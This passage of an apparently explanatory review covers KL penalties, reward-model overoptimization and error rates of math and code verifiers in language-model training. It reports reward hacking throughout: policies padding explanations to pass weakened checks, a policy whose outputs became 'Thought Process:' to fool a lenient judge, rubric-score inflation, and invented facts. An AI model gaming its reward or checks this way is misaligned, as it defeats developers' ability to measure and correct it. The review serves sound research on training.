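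Another option is to reward the missing behaviour. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The refusal rate on unanswerable word problems rose to between 79% and 85% in three of the four models, but reached only 4% in the smallest model. Accuracy fell by no more than 3 points on a sample of the MATH problems, and by 3 to 10 points on a small set of competition problems.

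A lower learning rate may reduce forgetting with even less loss of performance on the new task. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to match the token probabilities of larger teachers. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. When the training loss was forward KL from the teacher, accuracy on the new tasks was about the same at both rates. Forgetting differed little whether the student or the teacher generated the training text, which casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the policy learns from its own responses. These experiments did not use rewards, but the learning rate can also be lowered in reinforcement learning.

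Replay and extra rewards work best when developers know which behaviors the model might lose. Shi and colleagues could restore refusals because they had tested for them. A KL penalty on a broad range of prompts doesn't require this knowledge, but it also preserves the starting model's unwanted behaviors and makes changes that developers want harder to achieve. In TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his collaborators found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose to train without the penalty (β = 0).

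### A limit with two parts

If drift does harm even when the feedback is perfect, β should have two parts. One should depend on how much developers trust the feedback, and it can fall to zero as errors disappear. The other should depend on what the reward leaves out, such as other skills, safety behaviour and variety, and better feedback does not reduce it.

The earlier formula for jointly normal rewards, (rσ/c)²/2, shows roughly how the limit depends on the feedback's reliability and the other harm from drift. If the true reward has a standard deviation σ of 1 and each nat of drift does 0.2 points of other harm (c), the best limit is 10.1 nats at a correlation r of 0.9 and 12.5 at r = 1. Perfecting an already good reward therefore raises the limit by less than a quarter. Halving c, perhaps by replaying other data, would quadruple the limit.

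An experiment that varies only β cannot separate the two parts. If a trusted judge scores a policy higher at a higher β, the penalty may have kept the policy away from errors in the reward, or it may have preserved writing skills that the reward did not measure. Researchers would need to vary the accuracy of the feedback on the same tasks and also test abilities outside the reward. Runs with a nearly perfect check come closest to isolating the second part, and in those runs a penalty on the training prompts has so far had small or inconsistent effects on other skills. Most comparisons that favour β = 0 for mathematics tested only mathematics, so they did not measure any loss of other skills.

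## Whether more reliable reward models support more drift

If the drift limit should depend on how reliable the feedback is, a policy trained on a better reward model should be able to drift further before true reward starts to fall. Researchers test this by optimizing policies against reward models of different quality and scoring the resulting policies with a model they trust more.

### The founding experiment

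In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI reported the first careful measurement of overoptimization. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. With it they labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

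The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold score improves at first and b how strongly further drift bends the curve down. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

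One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100 draws, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000 draws, it picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. The gold model is more trustworthy than the proxies, but it is still a reward model, and the experiment does not measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

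### Where true reward peaks

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), which gives

KL = a²/(4b²).

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 draws per prompt, and the gain there is 1 point. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b·ln d. It reaches zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so

KL = exp(2(a/b − 1)).

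With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at e³, or about 20 nats, where the gain is 1.8 points. The table shows how the peak moves as b falls and a stays at 1. These values are only illustrations.

| b | Best-of-n: KL at peak (nats) | Best-of-n: gain | RL: KL at peak (nats) | RL: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 403 | 5.0 |

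Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the best-of-n peak out by a factor of 1.8 and the reinforcement-learning peak by a factor of 5.3. A developer who knows b only approximately can therefore estimate the best budget for reinforcement learning only very roughly. Underestimating b also loses more of the gain than overestimating it. Suppose b is really 0.3 and the developer stops at 20 nats, the best limit for b = 0.4. The gain is 2.5 instead of 3.1, a loss of a fifth. If b is really 0.4 and the developer continues to 106 nats, the best limit for b = 0.3, the gain is 0.7 instead of 1.8, a loss of more than three-fifths. If this formula is right, a developer who is unsure of the reward model should choose the tighter limit.

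### What moved the peak

For both methods, *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy size, so the peak predicted by the formula moves to a higher KL as the proxy grows. This is the most direct evidence that a better reward model supports more drift.

Gao and colleagues interpret the constant a as the loss from random noise in the proxy, which slows the rise in true reward but does not reverse it, as in the earlier jointly normal example. They think b mostly reflects the reward model's lower accuracy on responses unlike those it was trained on. If so, b measures how fast reliability declines with drift.

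More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the team found no clean formula for these effects. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

In this experiment, the right KL limit depended on the reward model and hardly at all on the size of the policy. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

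Retraining the reward model during the run should also move the peak. Suppose developers divide training into k equal stages and retrain the reward model on new comparisons between stages. If a and b stay the same and the stages' d values add up, the total gain is d · (a − b·ln(d/k)). The peak value of d is then k times as large and the peak KL is k² times as large, so two stages would allow four times the drift. Gao and colleagues derived the formula for the gain but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

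### A penalty that acted like early stopping

The team also varied the KL coefficient β, with the policy and the reward model fixed at 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted. A heavier penalty made the drift level off sooner, so it had the same effect on the gold score as ending the run early. It also produced a higher proxy score at the same KL, which widened the gap between the two scores.

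This finding separates whether drift needs a limit from whether a penalty is the best way to impose one, two questions that the debate about β often combines. The policy did need a limit, since its gold score eventually fell, but the penalty limited drift no better than a stopping rule did. A penalty may still be more convenient for a developer who has no trusted score to watch. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's clipping also slowed drift in every run, including those with no penalty.

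They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy produced by the previous one, and without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of those changes affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

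The difference is also large in recent models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), best-of-256 kept policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters within about 4.5 nats, while 600 steps of reinforcement learning took them to between 112 and 261 nats. We therefore cannot simply reuse a best-of-n budget for reinforcement learning.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

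Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preference pairs without first building a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the reference model and lowers that of the other. The policy's log-ratio to the reference model, multiplied by β, serves as an implicit reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. It used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The reinforcement learning formula fit this curve with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fit about as well. With loose limits, the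 models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

The smallest model drifted furthest and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. In these methods the policy also supplies the reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and this result need not conflict with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy in identifying the preferred response had no clear relation to the win rate.

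Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example that has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contain two comparisons between A and B, and each response wins one. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that always writes C, which is in neither comparison. With real data, too, most possible responses appear in no comparison, and training can move probability toward them without increasing the loss.

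### How much drift a set of comparisons supports

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the divergence budget K should grow with M, the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Their model treats training as a selection problem. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt. The policy then uses these comparisons to choose a relevant response. The base policy chooses without any information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. If the policy's KL from the base policy is at most K, then

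gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof has two short halves, one for drift and one for data. The first uses a general inequality: for any quantity f, its average under the policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen reward exceeds μ. Under the base policy this excess is normally distributed, so the average of e^f is at most exp(t²σ²/2). It follows that t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

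gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), the same limit Mroueh found.

For the other half, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM on average are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore cannot gain more than the average of Z, the largest excess reward among the relevant responses that annotators compared, or zero if all of them are below μ. Now e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t · excess) over those responses. Its average is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of this number, so

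gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

The best choice of t now gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), which completes the proof.

A policy can nearly reach this limit. If annotators compare every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses, they learn the group's full ranking, which a policy can use to gain almost σ√(2 · min(K, ln(p√(2M)))) when both quantities are large. The same holds with noisy labels, though it may take more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and there is none left for a larger budget to use.

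The supported budget grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 nats. If every response is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the budget from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the largest possible gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, or by 37%. If a tenth of the responses are relevant, the same increase in data raises the budget from 4.8 to 11.0 nats and the largest possible gain by about 50%.

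The theorem predicts that true reward levels off, rather than falls, once the budget exceeds ln(pM). In the theorem's model, the proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, so the policy receives on average exactly the reward that the proxy predicts. Aouad and colleagues warn that larger budgets risk overoptimization, but a decline in true reward must come from something outside this model, such as a trained reward model that overrates unfamiliar responses. The correlation-based penalty weight, by contrast, accounts for the worst errors.

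### Testing the effect of more data

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts, split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, and had the gold model compare the two responses in each pair. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then applied each proxy to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, either by best-of-n or by reweighting the responses with the exponential formula for the optimal policy. In the noisy runs, random labeling flipped 33.6% of the labels.

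They recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached and fitted four functions of M to these scores. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each function explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Selection | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
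| 4B | Clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly grows far more slowly than M or its square root, but it is less certain whether it follows √(ln M) or ln M. With clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish between the two functions for the smallest. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The two functions have nearly the same shape over this range of M.

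These fits test the height of the peak, but the advice about K concerns its location. The theory predicts a gain that grows like √(ln M), but finding one does not establish that the best budget grows like ln(pM), and p is hard to measure for real prompts. The rewards were also not exactly normally distributed. For all four prompts the researchers examined, low scores were more extreme than high ones.

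The larger gap is that nobody trained a policy. Reweighting 8,192 existing responses imitates the optimal policy under a KL penalty, but it cannot produce a response that the reference model did not write. For a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons, the formula supports at most 8.7 nats of drift. Wang and colleagues used such a reward model, and a policy trained on it finished above 110 nats, where its gold score had levelled off without falling significantly. Much of that drift probably had little to do with reward. The logarithm may describe how the useful part of the drift grows with data, but its value in nats is not a sensible cap for reinforcement learning.

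### Better judges in full training runs

More recent experiments have varied feedback quality in actual reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on medical and science questions. A judge model checked each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. The runs for each subject differed only in the judge. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, and the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92%.

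With the weaker judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its improvement. With the stronger judge, it was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. The researchers also tracked the criteria that the judge newly credited at each checkpoint. On medical questions, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Better feedback delayed the peak, as expected if the drift limit should depend on how reliable the feedback is. However, the curves plot scores against training steps, not drift in nats, and the two policies may have drifted at different speeds.

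Mahmoud and colleagues also found a possible stopping signal that needs no trusted judge. They compared the probabilities a policy gave to responses when its prompt included the rubric and when it didn't. In all four runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used the same weaker judge on rubrics from the same collection and took the gold score from a stronger model. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. On science questions it peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then averaged 50.4%. The fall was much steeper in science, perhaps because the judge was less accurate there. Mahmoud and colleagues found that it wrongly credited 20% of science criteria and 10% of medical ones, though the two benchmarks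 also differ in other ways. Policies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters declined similarly, with no clear trend by size, which agrees with the earlier finding about policy size.

A rubric score that peaks later does not always mean the responses have really improved. When judges compared whole responses without seeing the rubric, they preferred the starting model to the policy trained with the stronger judge. The trained policy covered more of the requested points but was less accurate, concise and relevant. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly could not have corrected this, because the rubric did not measure accuracy, concision or relevance.

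### Why accuracy does not locate the peak

Two equally accurate reward models can produce policies with different faults. For their reinforcement-learning runs, Wang and colleagues chose a Qwen and a Llama reward model that both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly and had almost the same correlation with the gold score (0.713 and 0.708). Policies trained on the Qwen model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Policies trained on the Llama model did so in only 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead. The average gold score levelled off in both cases and did not reflect either problem, because the evaluation prompts rarely included such questions.

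The same experiments do show a benefit from more data. In best-of-64, the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not match fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. The reinforcement-learning runs did not vary the amount of data in this way, but they did include a few values of β. With β = 0.001, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 with β = 0.01 and 0.05, so a looser limit did more harm, although the harm was small.

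A more accurate judge can even train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with an online version of DPO, in which a judge compares fresh pairs of responses throughout training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered directly, yet the direct judges produced policies with a higher peak gold score in seven of eight comparisons. In one series, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Liu and colleagues had found that reasoning judges trained better policies than direct ones, but in their work too, the judge that agreed less with the gold judge trained the better policy.

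Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. The lightest limit also worked best. With a direct judge, the peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, on a scale like the one used for chess players. This is evidence against assuming that a fallible judge always needs a tight limit. However, the runs were short, and the gold rating might have started to fall in a longer one. Raychev and colleagues also caution that the KL records are too unreliable to give a safe limit in nats. The gold model was a direct judge from the same family, and when a different model judged 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policies trained by direct judges in only 42.

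KL can be just as poor a predictor of the peak. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training that encourages varied responses instead of penalizing distance from the reference model. It reports similar KL values for models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but severe overoptimization only in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

Some imperfect proxies produce no peak in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n never does harm. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), under certain conditions the true reward in best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The outcome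 depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the responses that optimization favours.

### Curves for automatic checks

True reward can also fall when a fixed verifier supplies the feedback. Moya and colleagues trained a language model with an imperfect verifier, and the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured such a decline against an exact standard. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could compute exactly which features determined each decision. They trained the model for 150 steps on deliberately weakened checks and also scored every response with an exact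 check. The true reward started at 0.731. The ranking errors in the table come from test explanations scored before training, with ties counted as half an error.

| Check used in training | Ranking errors | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check (two runs) | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Merges some similar features (two runs) | 3% | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 13% | 0.692 |
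| Tests only whether the cited features suffice | 21% | 0.667 |
| Tests only the decision | 50% | 0.714 |

The two checks that did the most harm both rewarded padding. In the run with the lowest true reward, the proxy reward reached 0.94 because the model had learned to cite about eight features when three determined the decision. The check with the most ranking errors did less harm because nearly every response already stated the right decision and got full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The check that tested sufficiency did harm again in repeat runs with other models and settings, though the amount varied. A check's error rate is therefore only a rough guide to how much training it can support, because a policy can exploit some errors far more easily than others.

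## How reliable the checks on mathematics and code are

Arunkumar and colleagues weakened their checks on purpose, but the checks developers ordinarily use also make mistakes. The case for a loose limit on drift in mathematics and code assumes that a check returning an exact 0 or 1 deserves more trust than a learned score. Published error rates support that assumption for only some checks.

### Repeatability and validity

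A check is repeatable if it always gives the same response the same verdict, and valid if the verdict is right. If the stored answer is "1/2", a matcher that compares text will wrongly reject "0.5" every time, so it is repeatable but not valid. A reward model with fixed parameters is also repeatable, so repeatability does not distinguish automatic checks from learned ones.

When human labelers disagree, developers know that some of the labels are wrong. A single matcher produces no disagreements, so developers get no such warning. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record doesn't reveal the errors either, because the policy receives the same rewards and makes the same updates whether the responses that pass are all correct or some are wrong. Any alarm based only on prompts, responses, rewards and gradients would therefore go off just as often when there are no accepted errors as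 when there are many. To detect these errors, developers need outside information, such as a second check or a person who reads some of the responses that passed.

A second check can expose errors when it disagrees with the first. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit in which two configurations of the same answer-matching library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the stored ones. Agreement between checks is weaker evidence that they are right. In another study, nine leading judge models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

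### Answer matchers and answer keys

In mathematics, rule-based matchers rarely pass a wrong answer. In the results that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the answers the matchers passed were right, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these had failed because of language, formatting or notation.

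A matcher's reliability depends heavily on how developers set it up. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers, and spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in one of them. One setup also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more. *DAPO* avoids many of the formatting problems by converting answers to whole numbers. False rejections also hurt training. In one study, correcting them raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

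The stored answer can also be wrong. Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on theoretical physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* and at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as errors. They then consulted the experts who had supplied the solutions and found subtle mistakes in those solutions. After the experts corrected these, all the disputed answers turned out to be right, and Astra had missed only one problem in the suite. In training, a matcher using the original solutions would have penalized those correct answers and rewarded any response that repeated an expert's mistake.

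Errors in an answer key matter more as a model improves, so a key that works well early in training can give misleading feedback later. Suppose 5% of the stored answers are wrong. If the model is right half the time, about 5% of the answers that the matcher rejects are correct. If the model is right 98% of the time, about 71% of them are correct.

### Model-based verifiers

To reduce false rejections, developers can have a language model compare each response with the stored answer, but this often lets through more wrong answers. In one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

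Some of these errors are easy to trigger. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of responses that contained only a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. When a policy was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

A learned verifier can be stricter than many automatic checks. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

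A checker's accuracy on a fixed test set only roughly predicts its effect on training. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But xVerify, a trained verifier far more accurate than a common rule-based matcher, raised the policy's final score by only 0.8 points when it replaced the matcher as the source of reward. Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. One verifier that worked without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from the strongest.

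### Test suites

Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, for responses from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the true results with the verdicts from only the public tests that come with programming problems. They also measured checks of whether a logic-puzzle answer had a valid form, and a language model's checks for errors in its own mathematics. The ranges in the table cover the two model sizes.

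| Check | Benchmark | Wrong responses accepted | Passing responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | CodeContests | 9% | 20–21% |
| Public tests | LiveCodeBench | 11–12% | 24–26% |
| Public tests | TACO | 12–18% | 65–67% |
| Constraint checks | ZebraLogic | 44–65% | 73–78% |
| Language model checking itself | OlympiadBench | 88–91% | 44–46% |

For the smaller model, the public tests for CodeContests and TACO were almost equally strict, accepting 9% and 12% of wrong programs. Yet 21% of the passing programs were wrong on CodeContests and 65% on TACO, mainly because the TACO problems were harder. The figures imply that the model wrote a correct program about 25% of the time on CodeContests and 6% of the time on TACO, so correct programs made up a much smaller share of those that passed on TACO. A test suite that worked well on easy problems may therefore be unreliable on hard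 ones.

Larger test suites catch more errors. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and when researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Tests for more realistic tasks also miss errors. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software, an automated attacker found a known-wrong fix that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with several. Added tests can also reject correct code. A language model wrote extra tests to close these gaps, but 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct fix.

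### Proof checkers

With a proof checker such as Lean, the weak point is translating the intended problem into a formal statement. Suppose a translator makes a sign error, so that the statement is about whole numbers that are both positive and less than zero. No such numbers exist, so a valid proof can establish anything about them.

Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems. It reported 4,833 faults, 398 of which were confirmed by machine. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. When the translation into formal language is also automatic, its errors make the whole check less reliable. One system translated answers into Lean and then tried to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. This is worse than a good answer matcher on mathematics, even though the proof step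 is far more rigorous.

### Why random errors do little harm

Suppose a verifier passes each wrong response with probability a and fails each correct one with probability b, whatever the response contains. If the policy's accuracy is p, correct responses contribute p(1 − b) to the expected reward and wrong ones contribute (1 − p)a. Adding these gives

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) · p.

The first term does not depend on the policy, so the gradient of the expected reward is the gradient of accuracy multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the reward gradient points in the same direction as the accuracy gradient and is 0.7 times as long. Training still raises accuracy, but equally precise updates need about twice as many responses (1/0.7² is 2.04). If a and b add up to 1, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if they add up to more than 1, training lowers accuracy.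 If the errors in the MATH-500 comparison were random, the factor would be 0.90 for the matcher and 0.50 for the language model.

*Rate or Fate?* derives the same threshold, and its experiments on code generation broadly agree. With the factor at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor somewhat. For a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, errors of a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 leave 0.56 of the signal instead of 0.7.

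Random errors shrink the reward but not the KL penalty. At the optimum, the odds of a correct response rise by a factor of exp(0.7/β) instead of exp(1/β), as if β were 43% larger. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.2, the optimal policy is right 94% of the time with a perfect verifier and 79% of the time with this noisy one. A developer would lower β by 30% to undo the effect, so for errors of this kind, less reliable feedback requires a looser penalty, contrary to the usual advice.

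This is compatible with the earlier Bayesian calculation, in which a judge that is right 60% of the time required a β of 2.5, because that calculation treats a single verdict as the only evidence. Training collects many verdicts on similar responses, and random errors in them tend to cancel.

### Experiments with random errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, each with three tests. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote a group of responses, and with a fixed probability the researchers reversed all of the group's test results together. They measured the model's score on 90 other problems with the true test results, using three to six runs per setting.

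The clean runs scored 0.890. The average score stayed within 1 point of this at noise rates up to 20%, and was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40%. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing the results for a whole group of responses is an unusually mild kind of noise. It treats the best responses as the worst, which exactly reverses the update for that problem. At 20% noise, one update in five goes in the wrong direction and cancels one of the four correct ones, leaving 0.6 of the signal on average. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of individual responses, 10% noise gave a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups, though the 0.863 comes from only two runs.

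The researchers also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from that model kept rising. The paper's optimistic title therefore fits the results for random noise and for the larger model, but the researchers say they did not establish robustness to persistent biases.

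Other models and training methods have tolerated less noise. In a study of mathematics that Gupta and Joshi describe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed. Another study, which used a KL penalty, a fixed amount of training and no clipping, found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. The formula predicts some of these losses when the reward shrinks and the penalty does not.

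### Learning from worthless rewards

The formula predicts that a policy will learn nothing if a coin toss decides each reward. But in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. If this held generally, the reliability of feedback would hardly matter.

The gain was not general. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. Gupta and Joshi set out three explanations. The original researchers think that clipping strengthened the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to help. Others suspect that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, against 3.8%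 for a Llama model. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the effect and that strong models from other families also benefit.

Zhu and Kang replied in 2026 with *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They replaced correct stored answers with wrong answers that a model had produced. On inspection, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, so an experiment that seems to use only wrong labels may include many correct ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. With more than one attempt per problem, the trained models solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

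The two sides studied different kinds of error. A coin toss favours no particular response, but a wrong stored answer rewards the same mistake every time, and Zhu and Kang chose mistakes that a model was already inclined to make. A method that corrects for random errors failed on these labels even when it used the true error rates. The dispute is also a reason for caution about other evidence in this field, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

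### Errors that a policy can seek out

Consistent errors in a verifier can be much more harmful than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers with deliberate faults and used them to train two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to nearly 90% over 500 steps.

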